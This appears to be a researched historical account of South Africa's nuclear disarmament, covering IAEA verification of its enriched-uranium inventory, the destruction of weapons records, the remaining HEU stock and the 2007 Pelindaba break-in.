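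South Africa had capped the deeper shaft with concrete and photographed the cap. Rodents and birds had left tracks in the wet concrete, which accidentally served as a seal, because anyone who secretly broke the cap and poured another would have had to reproduce them.

Armscor drew up a plan for closing both shafts, with suggestions from the IAEA, and started work in June 1993. The Institute for Science and International Security's video *Rendering Useless of South African Test Shafts by ARMSCOR* (1993) shows the drilling through the covers that month. Perricos remembers the air force circling with the wrong coordinates, unable to find the site. The shafts lay in a desert nature reserve whose rules protected the dunes, so lorries had to bring sand from Upington. Between 26 and 30 July, workers filled the shafts with sand and scrap and cast plugs of reinforced concrete at several levels while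 inspectors watched. Members of the team returned on 11 August and pronounced the shafts useless.

The agreed standard defined "useless" as harder or more expensive to restore than to replace. By Kelley's dates, South Africa dug the first shaft in about thirteen months and the second in about seven. The concrete would therefore delay a future government by perhaps a year, with the added risk that satellites would detect the drilling again. That government wouldn't need a shaft for a gun-type bomb, which doesn't require a test.

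### Three dates for one event

The main accounts of when South Africa dismantled its weapons seem to conflict. Stumpf says the entire process was essentially complete towards the end of June 1991. The IAEA's team found the destruction of components and technical papers "nearly completed" in April 1993, almost two years later. Kelley writes that the weapons stayed intact at Circle, without their HEU, to allow a return to an active programme. On his account, the government decided to break them up only in 1993. ISIS, which interviewed South African officials, gives dates in between.

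| | Stumpf | IAEA | ISIS | Kelley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HEU back at the AEC | 5–6 September 1991 | 6 September 1991 | 6 September 1991 | 1991 |
| Other bomb parts destroyed | June 1991, if "entire process" includes them | Nearly complete in April 1993 | Many from 1992, the last in 1994 | 1993, and only partly |
| Documents destroyed | No separate date | 17–23 March 1993 | Most by 24 March 1993 | Mostly 1993 |

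The four sources mostly agree if "dismantling" means removing the HEU, which they all say was done by 1991. Stumpf's date is then correct, except for the last deliveries. It can't be correct for the whole process, because his own committee had orders to destroy the hardware and the design information as well. ISIS found that the main non-nuclear components, the detailed drawings and photographs of the parts all still existed after 1991. De Klerk's assurance that South Africa had fully dismantled its deterrent before joining the NPT in July 1991 is wrong for the same reason.

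Kelley's and ISIS's accounts are harder to reconcile. ISIS dates the start of much of the destruction to 1992, but in Kelley's chronology every weapon was still intact that year except for its HEU. Perhaps the work in 1992 involved spare parts and test models, but neither Kelley nor ISIS says so. "Intact" must also be read loosely, since workers had to open each device to remove the HEU. Presumably workers at Circle kept the parts of each weapon together.

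Of the four, only Kelley claims that the motive was to hedge, and he cites no document or official. He arrived after workers had destroyed or damaged the sensitive parts, so he can't have seen the intact weapons. Delay would also explain the facts, because officials would soon have to declare the HEU to the IAEA but had no deadline for the steel.

For about eighteen months as an NPT member, South Africa still had much of its bomb hardware in storage, most of its drawings, and the HEU for seven devices at Pelindaba. Some of the workforce also remained, although Advena had laid off half its staff in 1991. To rebuild a weapon, the government would have had to cast and machine a new core, and visiting inspectors would probably have noticed the missing HEU. Safeguards on the HEU were therefore the main thing keeping South Africa disarmed during that period.

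### Six days of shredding

On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. Officials finished on 23 March, the day before he told Parliament that the programme had existed. In *Speech by the State President, Mr. F. W. de Klerk* (1993), he said he had decided "last week" to call the joint session, so he made that decision in the same week that he ordered the documents destroyed.

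Three years earlier, the committee's instructions had already required the destruction of design information, so de Klerk did not devise it to undermine his own disclosure. But most of the papers were gone before Parliament or the ANC could ask for them. On the day of the speech, the ANC demanded the release of the official report on the dismantling, according to Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*. Two days later, *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'* (Carlin, 1993) reported official confirmation that all the relevant documentation had been shredded.

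That was an exaggeration. Circle had kept the build logs so that outsiders could see evidence of the programme. The IAEA's team advised South Africa to hold the archive records for another three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy them. Perricos describes following trucks full of the remaining records into the desert and burning the papers there. He did not want South Africa to keep the files that linked each part to a particular bomb, but he concedes that nobody can guarantee there were no copies. Burning the records also removed evidence that later investigators could have used, and this mattered more because the IAEA later lost most of its own notes.

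### What the auditor audited

De Klerk had appointed Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist, as independent auditor. Stumpf says that Mouton's job was to audit the entire process. Kelley, however, says that Mouton had no part in designing the process and largely confined himself to checking the removal of the HEU and its return to the AEC, which Kelley thinks he did well. According to Kelley, Mouton did not oversee the destruction of the other components or of the technical papers on physics and engineering.

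The IAEA's findings favour Kelley. Officials had kept no records of how they destroyed the parts of the demonstration device and the experimental models, so an auditor of the entire process would have had no records to check for those items. Even so, according to Kelley's chronology, the auditor certified the destruction of the whole programme on 23 March 1993, when parts of the weapons still existed.

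De Klerk relied on an audit years later, when reporters asked him about rumours that the programme's uranium had reached the black market. The Mail & Guardian quotes him as saying that "every milligramme" of the material in the devices was accounted for. Circle's weighings were only to a tenth of a gram, so he overstated the precision, but his claim is substantially correct for the HEU, though it does not cover the drawings.

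Kelley found the largest gap in the destruction at the AEC. Armscor's engineers at Circle, who carried it out, concentrated on the mechanical hardware they understood and paid little or no attention to computers and computer codes. They also spent little time on the records of the AEC, the one main participant outside Armscor's control. Yet the AEC had designed the first devices, written programs to model them and studied more advanced weapons.

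Officials also judged that the papers on implosion and tritium boosting were not sensitive, because that work had never led to a weapon. This seems backwards, since a revived South African programme would probably have had people who remembered how to build a gun-type bomb, and the papers on better weapons would have been more useful to it than the production drawings.

Engineers rewrote a number of other technical documents, removing the classified parts and keeping the rest for commercial purposes. A drawing from the implosion work appeared, without explanation, in a sales brochure advertising what one of Advena's milling machines could do. Nuclear Weapon Archive therefore overstates the destruction when it says that South Africa destroyed all the technical documentation from the weapons work. Its further claim that a later government would have to repeat much of the research may be true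 of manufacturing at Circle.

### What survives in the archives

For years officials told researchers that the state had destroyed most or all of the nuclear programme's papers. The archivist Verne Harris disputed this in an article for ZNetwork, written while governments were arguing over Iraq's weapons. He wrote that officials also refused requests on the grounds that they had already answered all the important questions and that further disclosure would undermine South Africa's commitment to non-proliferation.

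Harris accepted that nuclear papers were among the masses of sensitive records the state destroyed between 1990 and 1994. But researchers had found traces of others, sometimes in unlikely places, and he argued that the officials who dismantled the weapons and then managed what was left must have kept some files. He also thought the government could separate technical secrets from political history, because telling the public when ministers decided to build a bomb does not help anyone build one. At the least, he wanted a full account of the destruction and an audit of the surviving documents.

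Later releases support him on the political papers. SAHA (2010), the South African History Archive, describes a top-secret agreement on military ties with Israel, signed in 1975 by P. W. Botha and Shimon Peres, with a clause that kept the agreement's existence secret. The archive obtained it through a project that Harris, his colleague Sello Hatang and the political scientist Peter Liberman described in a 2004 article. The Wilson Center's *NPIHP Releases 20 Documents on the South African Nuclear Program* announced a collection, compiled by van Wyk, that covers nearly twenty-five years of policy. Even papers about the dismantling have survived. The Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990) is the authorisation de Klerk signed, and the South Africa Defence Force's *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990) sets out who could approve the removal of weapons from the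 vaults.

These are political and military papers, so officials could still be right that the weapon drawings are gone. But Harris's own article gives some reason for doubt. It quotes David Albright of ISIS, who opposed releasing everything because South Africa was "sitting on information terrorists would be drawn to". His warning would make little sense if all the technical material had been shredded.

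### The chemical and biological programme

South Africa's armed forces also ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, from 1981 to 1995. Rappert, Tandwa and Gould write in *Verification and Transparency* that its main aims were to give the armed forces a defensive capability and to develop chemical agents for controlling crowds and assassinating political activists.

South Africa's nuclear weapons broke no treaty it had joined when it built them, but its biological work violated the convention banning biological weapons, which it had ratified in 1975. Yet Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, points out that only the nuclear programme's dismantling was verified internationally. That verification took place after the dismantling. No international agency checked what Project Coast, the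 chemical and biological weapons programme, had made or what had become of it.

Testimony to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, indicates that the military copied Project Coast's technical records onto optical discs in 1993 and meant to destroy the originals. The state therefore planned to keep this knowledge, whereas it ordered the destruction of the nuclear programme's design information. The plan to destroy the originals failed, and investigators recovered trunks full of Project Coast documents after police arrested the project's head, Wouter Basson, in 1997. The commission examined Project Coast in public hearings the following year but chose not to investigate the nuclear programme.

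## Completeness: how inspectors checked that nothing was missing

On 30 October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors could check each entry by finding the container, weighing it and analysing the uranium inside, but they had no equally direct way to check that the list was complete.

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if the state has omitted nothing. Suppose a government lists ten ingots of HEU, and inspectors find ten in the vault, each with the stated weight and enrichment. The declaration is correct, but if an eleventh ingot is in an army depot, it isn't complete. Finding that ingot would prove the declaration incomplete, but searching a hundred depots and finding nothing wouldn't prove it complete, because there might be an ingot somewhere the inspectors hadn't searched.

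Former inspectors interviewed by PNNL recall coining the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the office of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, after debating whether a correct declaration was automatically a complete one. Iraq had just shown that a correct declaration could be incomplete. It had agreed to declare all its nuclear material and facilities, but a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim, which American aircraft bombed in January 1991, turned out to be a major producer of uranium concentrate. According to Kelley, the United States knew what the plant was making and the IAEA did not.

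In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked Blix to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Inspectors had to reconstruct past production, because HEU made and hidden in 1982 would still work in a bomb in 1992.

### Fifteen years of records

The Y-Plant had closed before the inspectors arrived, so they had to work out from written records what it had produced since its first stages started up at the end of 1974. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three IAEA safeguards officials, stressed that this depended heavily on South Africa's willingness to give inspectors access to disused plants and old operating records.

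Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many of them since the mid-1970s. The IAEA called this fortunate in its first report on the question, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The AEC at first offered only the Y-Plant's operating records, but the team wanted more. It received the plant's accounts and electricity figures, the records of a larger "semi-commercial" plant that made low-enriched uranium for Koeberg, a history of uranium imports, and the AEC's own yearly figures for material it could not account for. There was too much to check in full, so the team made random consistency checks and looked closely at periods when output had fluctuated.

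In September 1992 the IAEA reported mixed results. The amount of HEU listed in the inventory matched the amount that the AEC said the Y-Plant had sent for conversion and fabrication. But when the team compared the uranium-235 that had entered the Y-Plant with the amount that had left, the figures did not match, and the same was true at the semi-commercial plant. The IAEA called these "apparent discrepancies" and did not publish their size. It also reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. The agency suggested that the AEC might have measured its uranium badly, which could explain the discrepancies even if the inventory was complete.

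In February 1993, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* reported that experts were trying to decide whether losses specific to the South African enrichment process could explain the gap. South Africa kept the declared amount secret, but one official told the newspaper that the country seemed to have enriched more than 800 pounds (about 360 kg) of uranium between 1978 and 1989.

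### Why the waste mattered more than the product

An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. It only sorts it, so whatever goes in must come out somewhere. This gives the material balance:

F·f = P·p + W·w + L·l

The capital letters are masses of uranium: F for the feed, P for the enriched product, W for the depleted waste ("tails") and L for losses. Each small letter is the fraction of the corresponding mass that is uranium-235. The figures below are invented, but their proportions are typical of a plant that makes HEU from natural uranium.

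| | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 share | Uranium-235 (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed | 301,000 | 0.71% | 2,137 |
| HEU product | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Depleted waste | 300,000 | 0.56% | 1,680 |
| Losses | 500 | 1.4% | 7 |

The waste has a low concentration of uranium-235, but there is so much waste that it contains nearly four times as much uranium-235 as the HEU. If the instrument that measures the waste read 0.01 percentage point too low on every cylinder, the error across 300 tonnes would be 300,000 kg × 0.0001 = 30 kg of uranium-235. The accounts would show more than one significant quantity missing although nobody had taken anything. An instrument that read 0.01 percentage point too high would be more dangerous, because the managers could then remove 30 kg of uranium-235 in the form of HEU and the books would still balance.

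The total error is much smaller if each cylinder has its own error. With 270 cylinders, each holds about 1,111 kg of uranium, so an error of 0.01 percentage point in one of them is about 0.11 kg of uranium-235. Some cylinders read high and others low, so most of the errors cancel. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of cylinders, which gives 0.11 × √270, or about 1.8 kg. Taking more samples reduces this kind of error further, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the cylinders share. Inspectors can find a shared error only by measuring again with a different instrument or method.

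Stumpf reports that the Y-Plant had left more than 270 cylinders of waste, which contained far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. Because depleted uranium was worth little, the AEC had not analysed the cylinders accurately or mixed their contents, so a sample might not represent the rest of its cylinder. The AEC put the uncertainty in the enrichment of its waste at 15.6 per cent, which made any figure for HEU calculated from the balance uncertain by about 35 per cent. With errors that large, the balance could not have revealed the loss of enough HEU for a bomb.

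The other terms in the equation were also poorly measured. The AEC lacked suitable instruments for measuring uranium held up inside the equipment, and the plant's managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain it. The IAEA considered the AEC's yearly figures for unaccounted material so uncertain that it left them out of its evaluation. More uranium was in filters and other scrap, stored in thousands of drums on a hill at Pelindaba. Perricos remembers that it was hard to draw a proper random sample because that meant reaching the last drum in the last row, among cobras and pythons.

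Reported losses can also hide a diversion, since a manager can write off stolen uranium as gas that reacted with the pipework. The IAEA therefore obtained technical reports from when the plant was operating that described how much uranium its unusual process lost this way. It also ran many of its own analyses on the enriched and depleted uranium.

### What the Y-Plant could have made

Even perfect measurements would leave a gap in this method. If operators feed in unrecorded uranium and take out unrecorded HEU, the written figures still balance. South Africa had plenty of uranium to do this. Full safeguards do not apply to ore concentrate, so the state did not have to list the concentrate from its mines.

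The team therefore also estimated the most HEU that the Y-Plant could have produced. The number of working stages limits how much separation a plant can do in a day, regardless of the output its managers record. The operating records showed when the plant, each cascade and each stage had been available. Inspectors could compare these records with the feed and product registers, and with the electricity figures, because a running plant uses power. The Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* reports that the IAEA had to abandon material balances for the whole country and turned to the Y-Plant's daily logs.

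Shutdowns mattered as much as production because the plant could have made undeclared HEU while it was supposedly shut down. For example, a plant that could make 60 kg of HEU a year (an invented figure) could hide 120 kg by faking a two-year shutdown. An accident stopped the plant in August 1979, and the AEC said it withdrew no more enriched product until July 1981. From June to December 1986, the plant made low-enriched uranium for Koeberg instead of HEU. After September 1992, team members made four more visits and re-examined particular periods of operation and the shutdowns between them. The electricity figures began only in 1980, so the team could not use them to confirm the plant's output in 1978 and 1979 or the start of the long shutdown.

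One inspector recalls reconstructing the fifteen years of operations with hand calculators. The reconstruction would have been worthless if the AEC had forged the logs. South Africa would not let the team take the records out of the country, but it released some samples, and the FBI and agencies in other countries dated the paper and ink. According to Perricos, they all reached the same result. The inspector who recalls the calculations never doubted the logs, because he had learned to recognise the habits of the people who kept them.

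Dating ink shows when somebody wrote a number, but it doesn't show whether the number was true. Still, it seems unlikely that operators falsified production figures in 1982, because they would have had to keep thousands of logs, registers and meter readings consistent with one another to deceive inspectors whom South Africa then had no intention of admitting.

By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 missions to South Africa and carried out more than 150 inspections at individual sites. In August 1992 it had checked the stocks at different facilities almost simultaneously, which makes it hard to move material between facilities and have it counted twice. In September 1993 the agency reported that the AEC's explanations had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the Y-Plant. It considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with the feed, and that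 the declared HEU was consistent with what the plant could have made.

"Consistent" meant that any remaining discrepancy was no larger than expected from old records of this quality, not that it was zero. The IAEA again published no figures. The two methods together support the finding more strongly than either could alone, because a bad measurement of the waste would not distort an estimate based on running time. But both methods relied on the AEC's own records.

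De Klerk's disclosure in March 1993 also let inspectors audit the movements of HEU between the AEC and Armscor, including HEU that had gone to Circle to be made into alloy for SAFARI-1's fuel. In 1992 they had tried to account for the same metal without being told that Circle had handled it.

### Doubts outside the agency

Since the declared amount was secret, outsiders had to make their own estimates. In *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, a draft for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Cochran (1993) estimated that South Africa had 731 kg of roughly 90 per cent enriched uranium on hand, give or take 24 kg. He found a further difference in the inventory of two bombs' worth. His published article, *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994), put total production at the equivalent of 735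 kg, give or take 53 kg. That margin is nearly two significant quantities, so a calculation of this kind could not show whether one bomb's worth was missing.

American officials also disagreed about how likely it was that the declaration was honest. History News Network describes a dispute between the CIA director's Nonproliferation Center and the State Department's intelligence bureau, recorded in documents posted by the National Security Archive (2006). They raised the possibility that South Africa had transferred some of the material to another country. The State Department's analysts thought the evidence was too ambiguous for a verdict.

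No evidence of a false declaration has emerged since the end of apartheid, and this is probably better evidence that the declaration was complete than another round of calculations would be. The ANC had suggested in 1992 that the government might be hiding material, and from 1994 it controlled the organisations that would have hidden it. ANC governments have kept much of the programme's history secret, but they had little reason to protect any stockpile their predecessors had hidden.

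When South Africa's foreign minister presented the IAEA with a ploughshare made of metal from one of the bombs, Blix quoted the agency's finding that there was "no indication" of surviving sensitive components. He explained in the *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation* that the agency had worded the finding this way to reflect the "difficulty, indeed impossibility" of categorical statements in such work.

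### Where the inspectors could not look

Inspectors could not check some of the material because it was unrecorded, such as the natural and depleted uranium in the experimental devices. The IAEA could report only that it had no indication that substantial amounts were unaccounted for. The discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant also remained. The agency had given it lower priority because the plant was designed to make low-enriched uranium.

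The inspectors had agreed to other limits in advance. Kelley says they could not investigate foreign suppliers of materials, equipment, computer codes or expertise, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about delivery systems. People sometimes ignored these restrictions in private conversation. Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and says they did not prevent a successful outcome.

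Even so, the restrictions removed some useful checks. A count of the bombs or missiles adapted to carry nuclear devices would have given separate evidence of how many devices South Africa had planned. To protect the sellers, the AEC also withheld the shipping documents for low-enriched uranium that South Africa had imported in 1981 and that was not under safeguards. This made HEU production harder to check. Low-enriched uranium has already had much of the enrichment work done, so a plant that starts with it can produce far more HEU than one that starts with natural uranium. An estimate of the Y-Plant's capacity could therefore be badly wrong if the AEC had used the imports as feed. The IAEA analysed samples and found no evidence that it had.

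The double flash over the South Atlantic in September 1979 is still disputed, and the IAEA's 1993 report does not mention it. The HEU accounts lend some support to Stumpf's denial. According to the agency, the Y-Plant had produced enough HEU for a first device by the second half of 1979. If South Africa had exploded that HEU in September, it would presumably have had too little left for the device it loaded in November, because the August accident had halted production. But inspectors had no electricity figures for 1979, and they had agreed not to ask about foreign help.

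Inspectors investigated at least one suspicious trace. Kelley recalls that they unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium (HEU) at a firing site, which might have meant an undeclared experiment. They traced it to contamination from a workshop that had handled both natural uranium and HEU.

### Openness and cover stories

The literature often presents South Africa as the model of a cooperative state, with good reason. Inspectors went everywhere they asked to go, interviewed the people who had run the programme, and received a standing invitation to return. Stumpf describes the policy as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and says that South Africa adopted it even before joining the NPT.

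Pabian had followed the programme for the US Department of Energy for more than twenty years and had met its principal scientists. He considers South Africa's eventual transparency unprecedented, but argues that the government continued its deception for nearly two years after it joined the treaty. The IAEA's reports support his argument. South African officials gave inspectors innocent explanations for several sites in 1992, and the agency learned their real purpose a year later.

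At Vastrap, officials described the shed over the test shaft as an air force store and workshop. At Pelindaba, the team visited Building 5000. Officials said it was a general-purpose facility for experiments with chain reactions, used by a reactor group that the AEC had since disbanded, but the AEC had done early weapons work there. Officials also mentioned an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mossel Bay. In 1993 the IAEA reported that the reactor was meant partly for possibly producing plutonium and tritium.

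The explanations were all at least partly true, but none mentioned the weapons. South Africa was not obliged to mention them, but the omission was awkward for the agency. In September 1992 the agency reported no evidence that South Africa's list of facilities was incomplete, although its team had not yet visited Circle, where Armscor had built the bombs. Few readers would have guessed how much this finding left out, though it was defensible because Circle no longer held nuclear material.

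The concealment shows that a government can cooperate fully on the material it has to declare while misleading inspectors about everything else, so cooperation alone is weak evidence of completeness. It does not show that South Africa hid any HEU. The same officials who disguised the test shaft handed over the plant's accounts, which held up under long examination. South Africa's openness became much more useful after March 1993, when inspectors knew which questions to ask.

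The IAEA would probably have disclosed the weapons programme if the government had not admitted to it. Perricos says the agency would have had to, because South Africa had far more HEU than it could have needed for SAFARI-1.

### Destroying the evidence

Destroying drawings, components and records helps make disarmament permanent, but it also removes evidence a government needs to convince others that it has disarmed. South Africa wanted to do both, but it made the mistake of shredding most of its weapons papers before inviting anyone to check them. The first of Kelley's lessons for future disarmament is not to destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible.

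The AEC's production records survived because they were ordinary industrial paperwork, not weapons documents. As a result, the IAEA could be fairly precise about HEU but could say much less about implosion research, for which it had no similar logs to check against the declaration.

Better record-keeping would have solved only part of that problem. Accurate accounts show a shortfall when a kilogram of uranium-235 leaves a plant, but not when someone copies a drawing, and inspectors cannot calculate how many drawings there should be.

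The need to keep bomb designs from spreading made the inspection harder. Kelley was the only IAEA employee with the necessary clearance from a nuclear-armed state, and he conducted the interviews that touched on design. He was not allowed to share design information with the agency, so he gave Blix his findings without the details. He estimates that the weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium.

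### The agency loses its files

The IAEA then lost most of its own evidence. In Iraq it had worked under the United Nations and shared its findings with governments, but it wanted to keep control of the South African visits. Blix told the team to hand in all its records and not to keep member states informed. According to Kelley, ambassadors tried to use good dinners to get inspectors to talk. The records stayed locked up in Vienna, and no other copy existed.

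Perricos remembers giving his notes to Blix, who had an assistant put them in a safe. The notes passed from one director general to the next, and Perricos does not know what became of them. When IAEA staff searched in 2004, after several office moves and many retirements, they could find almost none of the detailed records or photographs. Some turned up in 2008, but according to Kelley's 2020 account, a file clerk destroyed them in 2009 before anyone could save them.

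The team had reasonable grounds to keep secret which component belonged to which bomb. But the missing files also covered where the inspectors went and how they worked. Nobody can now check their reasoning on the weapons in detail, and later writers depend on short official reports and the memories of a few people, some of whom have since died. The methods would have been useful to others. According to VERTIC (2021), South Africa is the only case in which anyone has tried in practice to verify how much fissile material an enrichment programme had produced outside safeguards. That year, VERTIC and the University of the Witwatersrand held a workshop on how much assurance from such work is enough.

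### The long wait for the broader conclusion

The IAEA's 1993 findings concerned mainly HEU and the weapons programme. Its "broader conclusion" is a more general judgement that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency reaches this conclusion only for states that have also accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. South Africa adopted one in September 2002.

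The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the agency first included South Africa among such states in its statement for 2010. According to the Arms Control Association, verifying the country's full uranium balance took 18 years.

Waste caused much of the delay. Kelley says that the IAEA officially finished verifying the correctness of the initial report by 1995, but analysis of mixed waste drums and heavily contaminated filters from the enrichment plants continued for years. He calls this an accounting problem and says that nobody feared a revival of the weapons programme. By his account, some HEU waste was not fully characterised until 2012, two years after the IAEA reached its broader conclusion.

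## Fissile material: the enriched uranium South Africa kept

South Africa destroyed its nuclear devices but kept the HEU that had been inside them. The South African Nuclear Energy Corporation (Necsa), which replaced the AEC, still stores what remains of it at Pelindaba. According to an official reply in Parliament, published on the People's Assembly website, the country has neither diluted the material nor sent it to the United States.

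South Africa could lawfully keep its enriched uranium because the NPT doesn't limit how much HEU a non-nuclear-weapon state may own or how highly it may enrich uranium, provided the IAEA can inspect the material. South Africa placed all its enriched uranium under safeguards in 1991, as Cirincione and colleagues record, but never told the public how much it had. In 2024 the energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, confirmed that the stock still existed. According to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024), even the level of enrichment was classified.

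### Reactor fuel and medical isotopes

The bombs accounted for less than half of the HEU South Africa made. Albright (2015) estimates in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* that the Y-Plant produced about 990 kg, enriched to an average of 68 per cent. The weapons programme received 478 kg of this, mostly at about 90 per cent, and the seven cores contained about 385 kg when the programme ended. Much of the rest was only about 45 per cent uranium-235, and the AEC assigned most of that to the SAFARI-1 research reactor.

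From about 1981, SAFARI-1 ran on this 45 per cent enriched fuel at roughly a quarter of its designed power. In 1994 the AEC began fuelling it with 90 per cent enriched uranium from the former weapons stock, and the reactor returned to full power. By 2009 it had used about 225 kg of that uranium.

The reactor also made medical isotopes. Operators placed small pieces of 45 per cent HEU, called targets, in the reactor, where neutrons from the fuel split some of the uranium-235. One of the products is molybdenum-99, which decays into the isotope that doctors use most often in diagnostic scans. Stumpf, who had run the dismantling, devised the plan to use the old weapons uranium this way. It became a good business, and South Africa met about 12 per cent of world demand in the 1990s and, for a time in the late 2000s, 20 to 25 per cent.

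Neither use got rid of much HEU. SAFARI-1 consumed only about 45 per cent of the uranium-235 in its fuel. On Albright's figures, the 225 kg of 90 per cent fuel would have left about 150 kg of uranium, still roughly 74 per cent uranium-235. A bomb-maker would first have to separate it chemically from highly radioactive waste, which is a serious obstacle but a different one from enrichment. The targets used so little uranium-235 that what remains is nearly as enriched as before.

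South Africa later switched both uses to low-enriched uranium. The government announced the conversion of the reactor's fuel in 2005 and finished it in 2008 or 2009 (sources differ). Isotope production took longer to convert, and some foreign regulators were slow to license isotopes made with low-enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019) reports that the United States gave $25 million towards this change in 2010 and that South Africa completed it in August 2017.

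The conversion ended South Africa's practical need for HEU, but it also ended the only use that steadily reduced the stock. In 2005 a Necsa official had said that all the remaining HEU would go into isotope production, which has not required any of it since 2017.

### How much is left

Published estimates of the stock range from about 220 kg to 800 kg, mostly because they count different things at different dates.

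| Date of stock | HEU (kg) | What the figure counts | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | about 800 | Everything declared to the IAEA | Experts cited by the James Martin Center |
| End of 2002 | 450–600 | Unirradiated HEU | ISIS estimate, cited by the James Martin Center |
| End of 2003 | 610–760 | All HEU, used and unused | ISIS estimate of 2005, cited by the James Martin Center |
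| End of 2014 | 700–750 | All HEU, used and unused | Albright, from production and reactor records |
| End of 2014 | 220–250 | Unused HEU at 80 or 90 per cent | Albright, same calculation |

Albright started with the enriched uranium the Y-Plant had made and subtracted what South Africa had diluted or lost by 1991. He used Necsa's published figures for the energy SAFARI-1 had produced to work out how much fuel it had burned. Isotope production was harder to estimate because sales figures are mostly private, so his range for the HEU in used targets is wide, at 185 to 315 kg.

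The total appears to have grown between 2003 and 2014, although South Africa had no working enrichment plant during that time. The difference is probably due to bookkeeping. The 2005 estimate subtracted about 150 kg of diluted HEU from the declared 800 kg, while Albright later treated the dilution as having happened before the 800 kg was counted.

His production figure also fits Cochran's estimate of about 735 kg, since the 677 kg of uranium-235 in the Y-Plant's output would make about 750 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

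For rearmament, the unused HEU at 80 or 90 per cent matters most, because it would need neither enrichment nor chemical recovery from used fuel. Albright divides it into 129 kg at about 90 per cent and 90 to 124 kg at about 80 per cent. The uranium-235 in it is therefore:

129 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.8 = 188 kg at the low end

129 × 0.9 + 124 × 0.8 = 215 kg at the high end

That is 7.5 to 8.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each, but it would be enough for only about four devices like the ones South Africa built, because their gun-type design used uranium inefficiently. The used fuel, leftover target material and any spare 45 per cent HEU would bring the total to roughly 18 significant quantities.

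Nobody seems to have published a newer detailed estimate for South Africa alone. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials' most recent global count, puts the unirradiated HEU in all non-nuclear-weapon states at about 4 tonnes at the start of 2025, all of it under safeguards, but gives no separate figure for South Africa. Albright's estimate should still be about right, though. Isotope production was using 5 to 10 kg of 45 per cent uranium a year by 2014, so it would have used at most about half a significant quantity more before conversion was complete. South Africa probably still has seven or eight significant quantities of unused weapons uranium in 2026.

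### The 2007 break-in

One night in November 2007, two groups of intruders broke into Pelindaba. The fullest public account is *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*, a March 2015 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity. The first group, four armed men, cut through a fence, slipped past an electrified wire, and switched off the electricity and some of the alarms. They stormed the emergency control centre, held one employee at gunpoint and shot another, then fled after employees fought back and called for help. The second group breached the fence elsewhere, and no one from either group was ever charged.

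The South African government called the break-in an ordinary burglary. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies mentions reports that the men wanted computers, and that a visiting IAEA security team found no evidence of a threat to the sensitive nuclear areas. American officials thought the men had come for the bomb-grade uranium, and a confidential South African security report supported this view. The intruders' skill with the alarms suggests planning or inside help, but thieves after computers could have had both. The intruders never reached the uranium, so their actions that night don't show whether they were after it.

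The American worry doesn't depend much on the answer. Armed men had reached the control room of a site that stored enough HEU for several bombs, and there was another security breach in April 2012. IAEA safeguards are of limited help because inspectors can establish that uranium is missing, but the state is responsible for guarding it.

### Washington asks for the uranium

The United States had pressed South Africa to give up the material since de Klerk's time, and it pressed harder after the break-in. In August 2011 President Obama proposed in a letter to President Jacob Zuma that South Africa turn its weapons uranium into safer reactor fuel with American help, and that the two governments announce the deal at a nuclear security summit in Seoul the next year. Zuma refused. In 2013 Obama asked only for the HEU in old reactor fuel and offered about 350 kg of fresh low-enriched fuel worth $5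 million in return. Technical experts held preliminary talks, but Zuma never accepted.

South African officials gave several reasons for keeping the HEU, not all of them consistent. Stumpf gave a commercial one. "Why would we give away a commercially valuable material", he asked, when it had earned so much foreign exchange? The isotope business was bringing in $85 million a year. But by 2015 South Africa could make the isotopes without HEU, and officials had fallen back on the hope that someone would discover a new use for it.

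Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's leading nuclear diplomat for many years, cared more about disarmament. At a 2006 symposium in Norway, he argued that countries should give up civilian highly enriched uranium (HEU) only if the nuclear powers also dealt with, at least, the HEU they had declared surplus to their arsenals. "People who smoke can't tell someone else not to smoke," he told the Center for Public Integrity. Gary Samore, Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, told Minty that nuclear disarmament was a fantasy and that waiting for it was an excuse for inaction.

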